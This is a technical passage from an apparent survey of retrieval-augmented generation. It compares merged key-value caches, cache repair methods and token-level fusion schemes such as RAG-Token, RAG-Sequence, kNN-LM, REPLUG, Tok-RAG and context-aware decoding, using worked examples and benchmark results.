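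This saving requires extra storage. Corallo and Papotti (2026), in *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, needed 11 GB to hold the caches of 1,222 short passages for Llama-3.1-8B. That is more than 100 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the text itself. In a stream of 2,417 MuSiQue questions, *RedKnot* (2026) found that 62% of the passages never came up again, and that storing all of them would take 524 GB with DeepSeek-V4. To avoid storing caches that won't be reused, it stores a passage only after several questions have used it.

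Merging helps when a few documents are popular. *KV-Repurpose* (Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) simulated such a workload with 30 GB of storage, in which a fifth of the requests began with the same text. Separate caches supplied 63.9% of the tokens, compared with 3.3% for prefix caching.

### What separate reading leaves out

When a model reads passages together, the earlier ones affect how it represents the later ones. In an experiment by Ikeda and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B read a person's name followed by a document. They stored only the document's part of the cache and reused it in a new prompt without the name. The model still produced the right name in at least one of three tries for 35 of 100 names, but never did when the original prompt had left the name out.

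In the bridge example, joint reading can add "designed the bridge" to the vectors for the designer's name in the second passage, if that passage comes after the first in the prompt. To answer the question, the model then only has to find a birthplace near a name it has already connected to the bridge. With merged caches, the model has to find the name in the first passage and use it to search the second while it processes the question and writes the answer.

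With merged caches, a model can fail even at a comparison. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one passage gave 1951 as the birth year of the musician Glenn Hughes, and another gave 1995 for Ross Lynch. Asked who was older, the model answered correctly when it read the passages together but named Lynch when it used merged caches, although both dates were available to it.

Encoding passages separately produces the same first-layer keys and values as reading them jointly, because each depends only on its own token. The stored vectors begin to differ from those of joint reading in the second layer, and the differences grow in later layers.

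Merged caches also differ from the input a model normally sees in training. Language models tend to put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is, and a prompt made from 20 caches has 20 such tokens. This can make the model's answers worse even when one passage contains the whole answer. Further training can teach a model to handle merged caches, but it can't supply information about the other passages that was never in the cache.

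### How much cross-passage attention is worth

Ikeda and colleagues corrected only the positions. On questions about a single research paper, merging left F1 unchanged at 0.42. With several documents per question, merging lowered F1 from 0.71 to 0.60 on HotpotQA, from 0.61 to 0.40 on MuSiQue and from 0.80 to 0.50 on 2WikiMQA. Without the irrelevant documents, merging still lowered F1 on 2WikiMQA by 0.21, so those documents explain only part of the loss.

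Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ImpRAG*, measured a much smaller effect. ImpRAG uses one model both to find passages and to answer from them. In a side experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B on Natural Questions with ten passages per question and compared three ways of encoding the passages:

| Encoding | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Each passage alone, with positions starting from zero | 51.7 |
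| Passages joined in one sequence, with attention between them blocked | 51.4 |
| Passages joined in one sequence, with full attention between them | 53.3 |

Numbering positions continuously across passages made almost no difference. Attention between passages added 1.6 to 1.9 points, which is 16 to 19 questions on a development set of 1,000, so some of the gain may be chance. Natural Questions also favours separate encoding, since a single passage usually contains the answer.

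The model's training matters as much as the questions do. Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?*, also used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten passages per question. With a model trained only on ordinary prompts, merging the caches cut the score on Natural Questions from 62.6 to 41.9. After training on passages that could not attend to one another, the model scored 57.1 with merged caches and 61.7 with joint reading. Most of the original loss on these questions therefore occurred because the model had not been trained on merged caches, and the lack of cross-passage attention accounted for 4.6 points.

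The same comparison gives a difference of 2.5 points on TriviaQA, 7.7 on HotpotQA and 9.7 on 2WikiMQA. Attention between passages helps most on multi-hop questions, as we would expect if its main use is to connect facts from different passages.

### Adjusting attention without training

In *APE*, Yang, Chen and Chen (2025) tried to make merged caches behave like joint reading without changing the model. Their method, Adaptive Parallel Encoding, computes every passage's cache after the same short prefix and loads that prefix only once, so the prompt has a single beginning. It also divides the attention scores of passage tokens by a temperature below one, which concentrates attention on the best matches. For example, a token that scores two points above another normally gets 7.4 times its weight, but at a temperature of 0.5 it gets 55 times. Finally, a scaling factor keeps the total attention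 on the passages close to what it was before.

With up to five passages per question, APE scored about 98% as high as joint reading. The gap grew from 0.5 to 1.1 points as the retriever improved, perhaps because better passages contain more information to connect in joint reading.

Corallo and Papotti, whose own method merges token predictions instead, tested APE with 90 passages per question. The scores below are the percentage of Mistral-Nemo's answers that contained the reference answer. Questions in QAMPARI and QUEST require lists of items spread over many documents.

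| Question set | APE, 90 passages | One prompt, 90 passages | One prompt, top passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38 | 76 | 60 |
| HotpotQA | 27 | 64 | 54 |
| MuSiQue | 11 | 28 | 17 |
| QAMPARI | 7 | 74 | 75 |
| QUEST | 1 | 19 | 38 |

APE did worse with 90 passages than the same model did with one, even on Natural Questions. The merged cache seems to have made it hard for the model to use any of the passages. Missing links between passages can't explain the drop, because a single passage has no links to other passages either.

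The number of passages may not be the only reason. Yang and colleagues ran APE with Llama-3.1-8B on 128,000 tokens of passages from the same collection of tests, and F1 on Natural Questions fell only from 24.5 to 21.9. They chose the temperature and scaling factor by searching on a small validation set, and warn that the method is sensitive to both. Differences in tuning could explain much of the gap between the two studies, which would make APE risky where the number and length of passages vary from question to question.

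### Restoring the interaction

Other methods repair merged caches by training the model or by recomputing part of the cache. Block-attention fine-tunes the model on passages that cannot attend to one another. CacheBlend recomputes a small share of the tokens with access to all the earlier passages, choosing the ones whose early-layer vectors differ most from those of joint reading. Tachibana and colleagues tested both methods, separately and together, and again counted the answers that contained the reference answer, in percent:

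| Method | 2WikiMQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged caches, no repair | 42.0 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 63.1 |
| CacheBlend, 15% of tokens recomputed | 65.9 | 66.1 | 57.1 | 73.8 |
| Block-attention | 68.8 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 74.5 |
| Both | 70.8 | 72.6 | 58.1 | 75.2 |
| Joint reading, ordinary model | 79.5 | 78.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |

Together, the two methods recovered between 77% and 85% of the loss. Block-attention's scores on 2WikiMQA and TriviaQA may be inflated because its training data included questions from both datasets.

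These repairs work less well as the prompt grows. On the RULER test with 4,000-token prompts, the combined method scored 86.5 and joint reading 94.8. At 124,000 tokens the scores were 56.7 and 80.2, and Block-attention alone scored 6.2. The longer prompts consisted of more than 200 separately encoded pieces. When Tachibana and colleagues put 16 documents into each piece, the gap to joint reading shrank from 24.5 points to 15.8.

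Merging therefore suits a few long documents better than many short passages, which is consistent with the single-document result from Ikeda and colleagues. Larger pieces are harder to reuse, though, because a question may need only one of the 16 documents.

The speed gain also depends on the software. In the main test by Tachibana and colleagues, the repaired cache produced the first token 80% sooner than joint reading at 124,000 tokens, but both methods used an attention routine that supports partial recomputation. With a faster standard routine, joint reading took about as long as the repaired cache.

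Wang and colleagues' FusionRAG does part of the repair in advance. For each passage, it finds the ten most similar passages in the collection and computes the passage's cache after the model has read those ten. Passages retrieved for the same question tend to resemble one another, so the cache already reflects text similar to the passages it will be merged with. When the question arrives, FusionRAG recomputes the cache for the 15% of tokens that the question attends to most. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, F1 was 0.722 with merged caches, 0.822 with recomputation alone, 0.860 with both steps and 0.869 with joint reading, so the full system recovered 94% of the F1 lost by merging caches.

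On the three multi-hop sets, it recovered between 56% and 100%, depending on the model. CacheBlend recovered only 6% on HotpotQA with Qwen3-32B. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, it left Qwen2.5-7B about as accurate as Qwen2.5-3B with joint reading, so using the smaller model would be a simpler way to save computation.

Bridging tokens are a third approach. KVLink trains special tokens that sit between passages and attend to everything before them, so they can carry information from one passage to the next. KV Packet learns vectors in advance to place before and after each passage's cache, so nothing has to be recomputed when the question arrives.

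*CacheRepair* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares KV Packet with its own method, a small network that predicts a correction for every token in the merged cache. KV Packet scored 1.5 F1 points higher on one set of multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-3B, a difference within the margin of error, but 10.2 points lower on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. Across three models and four question sets, the largest CacheRepair networks raised F1 by 2.1 to 26.1 points over unrepaired caches, and the first token arrived 1.7 to 4.6 times sooner than with joint reading.

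In a shorter training run on MuSiQue with Qwen2.5-3B, CacheRepair raised F1 from 14.6 to 24.6, while joint reading reached 31.6. A version of the network that could not pass information between passages scored 1.3, worse than no repair. Each model needs its own network, which must handle 2 to 6 million questions before it saves as much computing time as its training took.

### Compressed passages

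Compression can reduce the storage caches need. Zhang and colleagues scored 50.7 exact match on Natural Questions with uncompressed stored passage caches. Keeping half of each passage's tokens lowered the score to 49.9. Product quantization, which replaces groups of numbers with entries from a small codebook, made the caches eight times smaller and lowered the score to 50.3.

REFRAG, a system that Meta researchers presented in 2025, compresses the passages before the answering model reads them. A small encoder turns each short stretch of text, for example 16 tokens, into one vector, which the system can compute in advance. The answering model reads these vectors in place of the tokens. At 16 tokens per vector, 10,000 tokens of passages become 625 vectors, few enough for the model to read together with full attention between passages. A trained policy selects a few stretches to include as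 full text. The vectors may lose exact names and dates, so the answer can depend on whether the policy selects the right stretches.

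## Token-level fusion by averaging next-word predictions

With merged caches, the model reads the passages separately but still combines them in a single run. Token-level fusion keeps them apart for longer by running the model once for each passage, together with the question, and averaging the resulting next-token distributions. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method and the name RAG. Its model never had two passages in the same prompt.

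### The two formulas

Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question *x*, a retriever found a handful of close passages, and BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, read each one together with the question. The retriever also supplied a weight for each passage *z*. It took the inner product of the passage vector **d** and the question vector **q** as a score, and softmax turned the scores into weights that add up to one:

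$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{d}(z)\cdot\mathbf{q}(x)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\mathbf{d}(z')\cdot\mathbf{q}(x)}}$$

We can read the weight as the probability that *z* is the right passage to answer from. The system doesn't know which passage is right, so it averages over the possibilities. RAG-Token does this at every token of the answer:

$$p_{\text{Token}}(y \mid x) \approx \prod_{i} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

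RAG-Sequence does it once, over whole answers:

$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

Here *y* with the subscript *i* is the *i*-th token of the answer, and *y* with the subscript <*i* is all the tokens before it. The two formulas contain the same terms with the sum and the product swapped. RAG-Token allows each token to come from a different passage, while RAG-Sequence treats the whole answer as coming from one unknown passage. If the answer is a single token, the formulas are identical.

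Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the retriever's question encoder together on question-answer pairs, without labels showing which passage to retrieve. If a passage made the correct answer more probable, training raised that passage's weight for similar questions.

### The bridge example in numbers

Suppose the retriever gives Passage 1 a weight of 0.6 and Passage 2 a weight of 0.4, leaving out the distractor. With Passage 1, the model gives 1936 a probability of 0.9 and 1937 a probability of 0.1. Passage 1 doesn't state the length, so the model splits its probability evenly between 1,200 and 1,280 metres. With Passage 2, it gives a probability of 0.9 to 1937 for the year and 0.9 to 1,280 metres for the length.

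RAG-Token first averages the predictions for the year, which gives 1936 a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 and 1937 a probability of 0.42. It then gives the length 1,280 a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. RAG-Sequence instead calculates the probability of each complete answer under each passage and then averages those probabilities.

| Answer | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
|---|---|---|
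| 1936, 1,280 m | 0.58 × 0.66 = 0.383 | 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.306 |
| 1937, 1,280 m | 0.42 × 0.66 = 0.277 | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.354 |
| 1936, 1,200 m | 0.58 × 0.34 = 0.197 | 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.274 |
| 1937, 1,200 m | 0.42 × 0.34 = 0.143 | 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.066 |

RAG-Token prefers "1936, 1,280", a pair that neither passage contains. RAG-Sequence prefers "1937, 1,280", which is exactly what Passage 2 has.

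The length changes which year RAG-Sequence chooses. Passage 2 makes one complete answer very probable (0.81), while no complete answer gets more than 0.45 from Passage 1, because half the probability goes to the wrong length. RAG-Sequence therefore favours passages that cover the whole question. This is often sensible, but a passage that gives the length isn't necessarily more reliable about the year. If the bridge did open in 1936, RAG-Token has combined the passages into a correct answer that RAG-Sequence misses.

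### Weights that change as the answer grows

RAG-Sequence looks like answer-level fusion because it scores complete answers, but we can rewrite it as token-level averaging with weights that change. Before token *i*, let the weight of passage *z* be its original weight times the probability it gave to the answer so far, rescaled so that the weights add up to one:

$$w_i(z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\prod_{j<i} p(y_j \mid x, z, y_{<j})}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid x)\prod_{j<i} p(y_j \mid x, z', y_{<j})}$$

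This is Bayes' rule, with the answer so far as the evidence about which passage is the right one. Now average the predictions for the next token with these weights. If *S* with the subscript *i* is the sum over passages of the original weight times the probability of the first *i* tokens, the average comes to:

$$\sum_z w_i(z)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i}) = \frac{S_i}{S_{i-1}}$$

Multiplying these fractions over the whole answer cancels every term except the last one, which is the RAG-Sequence formula. The first denominator is 1 because the original weights add up to one. RAG-Token instead keeps the original weights throughout the answer.

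In the example, once the answer contains "1937", the weights change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.14 and 0.86. The length 1,280 then gets a probability of 0.843, and 0.42 × 0.843 gives the same 0.354 as before.

In the example, both methods give 1936 a probability of 0.58 as the first token, because there is nothing to update yet. A system that always picks the most probable next token will therefore write 1936 under either formula and never reach the answer that RAG-Sequence ranks highest. To find that answer, the system has to look ahead, as beam search does by keeping several partial answers and comparing them later.

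Lewis and colleagues used one ordinary beam search for RAG-Token. For RAG-Sequence, they ran a separate beam search for each passage, collected the candidate answers, and ran the model again to score each candidate under the passages whose search had not produced it. A faster version skips the extra runs and treats the missing probabilities as zero, which in the example could lower the score of "1937, 1,280" from 0.354 to 0.324.

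*BERAG* (Chen, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applies the updated weights directly, token by token, to questions about images. A small network sets the starting weights from the model's own reading of each passage, without using the retriever's scores. On Encyclopedic-VQA, a set of image questions about Wikipedia topics, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model's score rose steadily from 63.4 with five passages to 71.8 with 50. When the same model was fine-tuned to read all the passages in one prompt, its score fell from 59.4 to 55.5. On InfoSeek, BERAG's score peaked at ten passages and then declined slightly.

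Moving the correct passage up or down the list made no difference to BERAG, because its formula is a sum, which doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But its margin over the single prompt is hard to interpret, because BERAG's training examples always included the correct passage, while the single-prompt model trained on the retriever's top five, which sometimes lacked it. Chen and colleagues also found that models need this fine-tuning before the method is useful, so it can't simply be added to an existing model.

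### When stitching helps

Lewis and colleagues give an example where taking tokens from different passages is useful. They had RAG-Token write a quiz clue for the answer "Hemingway". One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and the clue named both books. When the model began to write each title, the passage containing that title dominated the prediction. After the first token of a title, the influence of the passages evened out, and BART could complete the title from "The Sun" without any passage. So the passages only had to steer the model at a few points, and it could supply the remaining tokens from its parametric knowledge.

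Multi-hop questions need more than this, because the relevance of one passage depends on another. When each passage has its own run, the link between them has to appear in the answer so far. In the question about the birthplace of the bridge's designer, the run with the biography has no evidence that its subject designed the bridge. But if the model writes "The designer was Anna Keller, who was born in", that run receives the name as part of the answer and can supply the city. This works only if the answer mentions the designer, so it fails when the model replies with just the name of a city.

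Updated weights can lead to the wrong answer here. Suppose both passages start with a weight of 0.5. The model gives the designer's name a probability of 0.9 with the passage about the bridge and 0.1 with the biography. For the birthplace, it gives Basel 0.9 with the biography. With the bridge passage, it gives Basel 0.1 and Lyon, where the bridge stands, 0.3. With fixed weights, Basel beats Lyon by 0.50 to 0.15. With updated weights, the biography's weight has dropped to 0.1 because the model gave the name a low probability with it, and Lyon beats Basel by 0.27 to 0.18.

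The problem with fixed weights is that the retriever sets them from the question alone. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) measured how well different scores separate the needed paragraphs from distractors on 543 HotpotQA questions where one paragraph leads to the other. Similarity to the question ranked the linking paragraph above a distractor about 93% of the time, but the answer paragraph only 80% of the time. A model that checked whether each paragraph supported the correct answer did worse, at 70% and 61%, because the claim it was checking required both paragraphs. On questions that name both things they ask about, such as comparisons between two people, the gap in similarity scores nearly disappeared. So when a question requires a chain of facts, the passage with the final answer is likely to start with too little weight.

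### When it misleads

Stitching goes wrong when the passages disagree, as with "1936, 1,280", or describe different things. The distractor about another bridge can supply a length, and the formula has no check that the length and the year belong to the same bridge.

With averaging, passages that lack the answer can also outweigh the one that has it. Suppose ten passages have equal weights and only one contains the length. Its run gives 1,280 a probability of 0.9, contributing 0.09 to the average. If the same mistaken memory leads the other nine runs to give 1,200 a probability of 0.3, they contribute 0.27 to the average for 1,200. Updated weights would reduce the influence of irrelevant passages if they had predicted earlier tokens badly, which may be why RAG-Sequence kept improving on Natural Questions as Lewis and colleagues added passages, while RAG-Token peaked at ten.

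Corallo and Papotti tested averaging against a rule that takes each token from whichever run is most confident, after adjusting for the passage's relevance. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the most-confident rule scored 64 and averaging 56. Multiplying the distributions together, which favours tokens that every run finds plausible, scored 46. On Natural Questions, averaging scored 87 and the other two rules 85. Corallo and Papotti suggest that multi-hop questions need sharp switches from one passage to another. In a HotpotQA question that they traced, the model drew first on the passage with the linking fact and then on the one with the answer. The two-point difference on Natural Questions is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it is consistent with averaging working well enough when one passage contains all the needed information.

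### Nearest-neighbour language models

Token-level fusion can look up individual words in context instead of passages. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) presented a model that does this, kNN-LM, in *Generalization through Memorization*, six months before RAG.

The system first runs a trained model over a text collection and stores an entry for every token. The entry's key is the vector that the model computed for the text before the token, and its value is the token itself. When the model later writes or scores new text, it does the following at each step:

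1. It computes the vector *f*(*x*) for the text so far, along with its usual next-token distribution.
2. It searches the store for the 1,024 keys nearest to that vector.
3. It turns the distances into weights with softmax, so that nearer neighbours count for more, and adds up the weights of neighbours that have the same next token.
4. It mixes the result with the model's own distribution, using a fixed weight λ.

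The third and fourth steps are, with *N* as the set of neighbours and *d* as the squared distance:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{(k_i, v_i) \in N,\; v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}$$

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the search returns three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, followed by the tokens 1937, 1936 and 1937. The neighbours' weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so together they give 1937 a probability of about 0.76. If the model alone gives 1936 a probability of 0.4 and 1937 a probability of 0.3, then with λ = 0.25 the mixture gives 1937 about 0.41 and 1936 about 0.36.

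In an example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the text read "as Micaela in Bizet's", and the correct next word was *Carmen*. The model gave *Carmen* a probability of 0.17, while the nearest neighbours together gave it 0.62. The closest neighbour was a sentence about Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, "including Bizet's". The method helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a memory of the document's own recent words lowered it to 15.79, a record at the time. The store held only the model's training text, so retrieval helped even without new data. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens and given a store of 3 billion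 reached 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

Mixing in a simpler model that matches runs of identical words gained only 0.2 points, so the vectors helped with more than finding the same phrase elsewhere. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) points out that both halves of the mixture compare the vector for the text so far with other vectors and apply softmax. The ordinary language model uses one vector for each word in its vocabulary, and the store adds one for every occurrence of a word.

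Khandelwal and colleagues compressed each key to 64 bytes, but the store's keys for 2.87 billion tokens of Wikipedia still take up about 180 GB. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, which is different from writing a good answer. The section on coherence covers how kNN-LM does at longer writing.

### REPLUG

Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, returned to averaging over passages, this time with models too large for the researchers to retrain, such as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. REPLUG retrieves the ten passages closest to the input, puts each one in front of the input in a separate run, and averages the next-token probabilities. This is RAG-Token's formula with a frozen model. The weights come from the cosine similarity *s* between the vectors of passage *d* and input *x*:

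$$\lambda(d, x) = \frac{e^{s(d,x)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{s(d',x)}}$$

Because cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, these weights are nearly equal. A passage with a similarity of 0.8 gets only about 1.2 times the weight of one with 0.6. REPLUG is therefore close to a plain average, and a passage that contains the answer has little more influence than the others.

Shi and colleagues also trained the retriever to suit the language model. For each of 800,000 snippets of text, they retrieved 20 passages and used a smaller GPT-3 model to measure how probable each passage made the true continuation. They then adjusted the retriever to rank passages higher when they made the continuation more probable. The scores below are for Codex, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

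| Test | Codex alone | With REPLUG | With REPLUG and the trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.6 | 44.7 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 73.6 | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| MMLU | 68.3 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

Most of the gain comes from having passages at all. With ten passages from the same untrained retriever in a single prompt, Codex scored 44.2 on Natural Questions and 76.0 on TriviaQA, within a point of REPLUG. Averaging does not help without relevant text, though. When Shi and colleagues averaged over random passages, GPT-3 predicted text worse than with retrieved ones.

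The results are dated, since Codex has long been superseded and context windows were then so small that ten passages were a lot to fit in. REPLUG averaged predictions partly to get around that limit.

### Choosing between memory and passages

RAG-Token and REPLUG average next-token predictions over the retrieved passages, but neither also runs the model without passages to see what it would predict from its own knowledge. In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) study when the passages help predict the next token and when they hurt.

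Their theory treats the model's prediction as a mixture over hidden "concepts", which are something like topics or points of view that shape what comes next. One concept, *c*\*, comes from the retrieved passages, and the others come from training. Xu and colleagues derive how much influence each of the other concepts *c* keeps once the model has read the passages. It shrinks exponentially as the following difference grows:

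$$\underbrace{KL\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid c)\big)}_{\text{benefit}} - \underbrace{KL\big(p_R(r)\,\|\,p(r \mid c^*)\big)}_{\text{detriment}}$$

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. Here *r* is a passage and *p* with the subscript *R* is the distribution of the retrieved text. The benefit is large when the passages are very different from the model's existing knowledge. The detriment is large when the model resists the passages even while following their concept, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the passages conflict with the model's high-confidence knowledge.

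Neither benefit nor detriment depends on whether the passages are true. A passage full of invented facts also differs from what the model knows, so it would count as a benefit unless the model resisted it. The derivation relies on approximations, and its main result is that benefit minus detriment is "approximately positively correlated" with a quantity the system can estimate.

That result gives a simple rule. The benefit of the passages outweighs the detriment if the model's next-token prediction with them is closer to the distribution of the passages themselves than to the model's prediction without them.

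Tok-RAG, the method built on this rule, runs the model twice in parallel, once with all the passages in the prompt and once with none. It therefore still combines the passages themselves at the context level. When both runs produce the same token, Tok-RAG keeps it. When they differ, it uses the rule to choose one of the two tokens and appends that token to both runs.

The passages' own distribution is the hard part to estimate, because no run of the model produces it. Xu and colleagues found that in LLaMA-2-7B, attention to the passages peaks in the middle layers and falls in the last eight or so, where the model's word predictions begin to diverge from those of the run without passages. Tok-RAG finds this turning point for each token and estimates the passages' distribution there, using the attention on each passage word and the similarity of those words to the token the model is about to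 write.

Xu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B while varying the share of irrelevant passages among those retrieved. The table gives accuracy for ordinary RAG, then for Tok-RAG:

| Question set | All passages irrelevant | 60% irrelevant | None irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43.8 → 53.5 | 71.3 → 77.6 | 81.9 → 85.7 |
| WebQuestions | 23.9 → 32.9 | 40.6 → 47.3 | 53.1 → 57.3 |
| SQuAD | 8.6 → 12.8 | 43.2 → 44.5 | 67.2 → 68.1 |

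The gains are largest when every passage is irrelevant, as expected for a method that can fall back on the model's memory. They are small on SQuAD. Tok-RAG took 15% more time and 37% more graphics memory than ordinary RAG.

Another of their experiments measured how well the rule identified the correct run on tokens where exactly one of the two runs was right, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With LLaMA-2-7B, the rule scored 82 on WikiText and 71 on Natural Questions. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it scored 58.5, and comparing how confident the two runs were scored 57.0. So the rule is a weak guide on factual questions for some models, and much of its value there may come from the difference in confidence.

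Most later work addresses the same question without the theory. BERAG adds an empty passage to the list, so the model's unaided answer is weighted and updated along with the passages. On 256 InfoSeek questions, Chen and colleagues used whether the empty passage had the highest weight to predict whether the retriever had missed the right passage. The prediction was correct in 93% of cases with one passage and 83% with five, while GPT-4o-mini, asked directly, was correct in 76% to 79%. GuarantRAG, by Zhao and colleagues, also uses two sources, an answer from the model's own knowledge and another based on the passages. It blends parts of the passage-based answer into the generation, whereas Tok-RAG picks one token or the other.

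### One run per passage, for every token

Averaging over passages requires running the model once per passage for each token. A 50-token answer from ten passages takes 500 next-token predictions, compared with 50 for a single prompt. A graphics processor can process the passages in parallel, so generation time grows much less than the amount of computation. For each token, kNN-LM needs one run plus a search, and Tok-RAG needs two runs.

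Reading the passages is cheaper than in a single prompt, for the reason given earlier: attention never links one passage to another. Writing the answer is slower. In each run, the new token attends to only one passage, so the total attention to the passages is about the same as with one long prompt, but every run also has to attend to its own copy of the question. Chen and colleagues timed both phases with 50 passages:

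| Questions and prompt length | Method | First token (seconds) | Each later token (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic-VQA, 15,000 tokens | One prompt | 2.31 | 14.7 |
| | BERAG | 1.99 | 19.5 |
| | BERAG with pruning | 2.00 | 14.4 |
| InfoSeek, 94,900 tokens | One prompt | 35.2 | 25.2 |
| | BERAG | 10.5 | 35.7 |
| | BERAG with pruning | 10.5 | 17.2 |

Stored caches cut the reading time further. Corallo and Papotti got the first token in 0.14 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds for one long prompt. But for a 512-token answer from 65,000 tokens of passages, the whole process was only about 1.7 times as fast, because the caches don't speed up generating the answer.

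At each token, BERAG prunes passages whose updated weights have become tiny, keeping the fewest passages whose weights add up to more than 1 − 1/(2*K*), where *K* is the number of passages. With 50 passages, the threshold is 0.99. Pruning barely changed the scores on either set of questions, most of which presumably need only one passage.

It would be riskier on the bridge question. With two passages, the threshold is 0.75, so the system starts with both. If it writes 1936, Passage 1's weight rises to 0.93 and the system drops Passage 2, the only one that gives the length.

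Shi and colleagues could treat GPT-3 as a "black box" because its interface returned the next-token probabilities needed for averaging. Corallo and Papotti note that some commercial models now return only the chosen tokens or the probabilities of a few candidates, which isn't enough to combine full distributions.

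## Token-level fusion by contrast and relevance weighting

When a system averages probabilities, as RAG-Token and REPLUG do, a passage can add support for a token but can't take any away. Most newer token-level methods combine logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, so one run of the model can lower a token's score even if another run scores it highly.

### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

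Adding the logits from two runs has the same effect as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to one, because softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, and e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b.

Suppose the model gives 1937 a probability of 0.9 with one passage about the bridge and 0.01 with another. It gives 1936 a probability of 0.05 with the first passage and 0.6 with the second, and the rest goes to other years.

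| Token | First passage | Second passage | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.009 |
| 1936 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.030 |

Averaging picks 1937. Multiplying picks 1936 by more than three to one, because the run with the second passage has in effect vetoed 1937.

The veto is useful if the second passage gives a different year. If that passage doesn't mention the year, the 0.01 is only the model's guess and can eliminate a correct answer. This may be why multiplying probabilities did worst when Corallo and Papotti compared ways of merging separate passages on HotpotQA.

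Multiplication works better when both runs have read the evidence. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Decoding*, put all the passages in two prompts, one with the question and one without it, and combined the two next-token distributions:

$$\log q(t) = (1-\eta)\log p_{\text{full}}(t) + \eta \log p_{\text{passages}}(t) - \text{constant}$$

The weight η grows when the two runs disagree and when the retriever's scores are high. In one biography, η was 0.06 for the word "The" and 0.66 for the birth year 1947, so the method intervened mostly on facts.

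Llama-3-8B was evaluated with FActScore, the percentage of separate facts in a generated biography that are judged correct. Multiplying the two runs scored 84.5, averaging the same runs scored 82.5, and ordinary RAG scored 71.2. When the second run had the question but no passages, the score was 76.5. The second run's input therefore mattered more than the choice between multiplying and averaging.

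### Context-aware decoding

A system can also subtract logits. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which runs the model with and without the retrieved text and scores each token *t* as follows:

$$\text{score}(t) = (1+\beta)\, z_{\text{with}}(t) - \beta\, z_{\text{without}}(t)$$

This is the ordinary logit plus β times the change that the passage caused. Suppose the model remembers 1936 and the passage says 1937. With β = 1, the scores are:

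| Token | Logit with passage | Logit without | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| 1936 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.2 − 2.5 = 1.9 |

If 1936 and 1937 are the only two candidates, ordinary decoding gives 1936 a probability of 55%. The passage raised the score of 1937 by 1.5 and lowered that of 1936 by 0.3. Context-aware decoding counts both changes a second time, which gives 1937 a probability of 83%. In this example, any β above 0.11 changes the answer to 1937.

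Shi and colleagues report that LLaMA, given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, still answered that the country had won two.

Context-aware decoding was tested on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions that replaces the answer in each passage with a random name of a person, place or thing. LLaMA-30B gave the replacement answer for 9.6% of questions with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model, which was already tuned to follow instructions, gained much less, rising from 73.0% to 77.1%. On the original passages, its score fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. NQ-Swap counts a false answer as correct if the passage contains it, so it measures faithfulness to the passage rather than factual accuracy.

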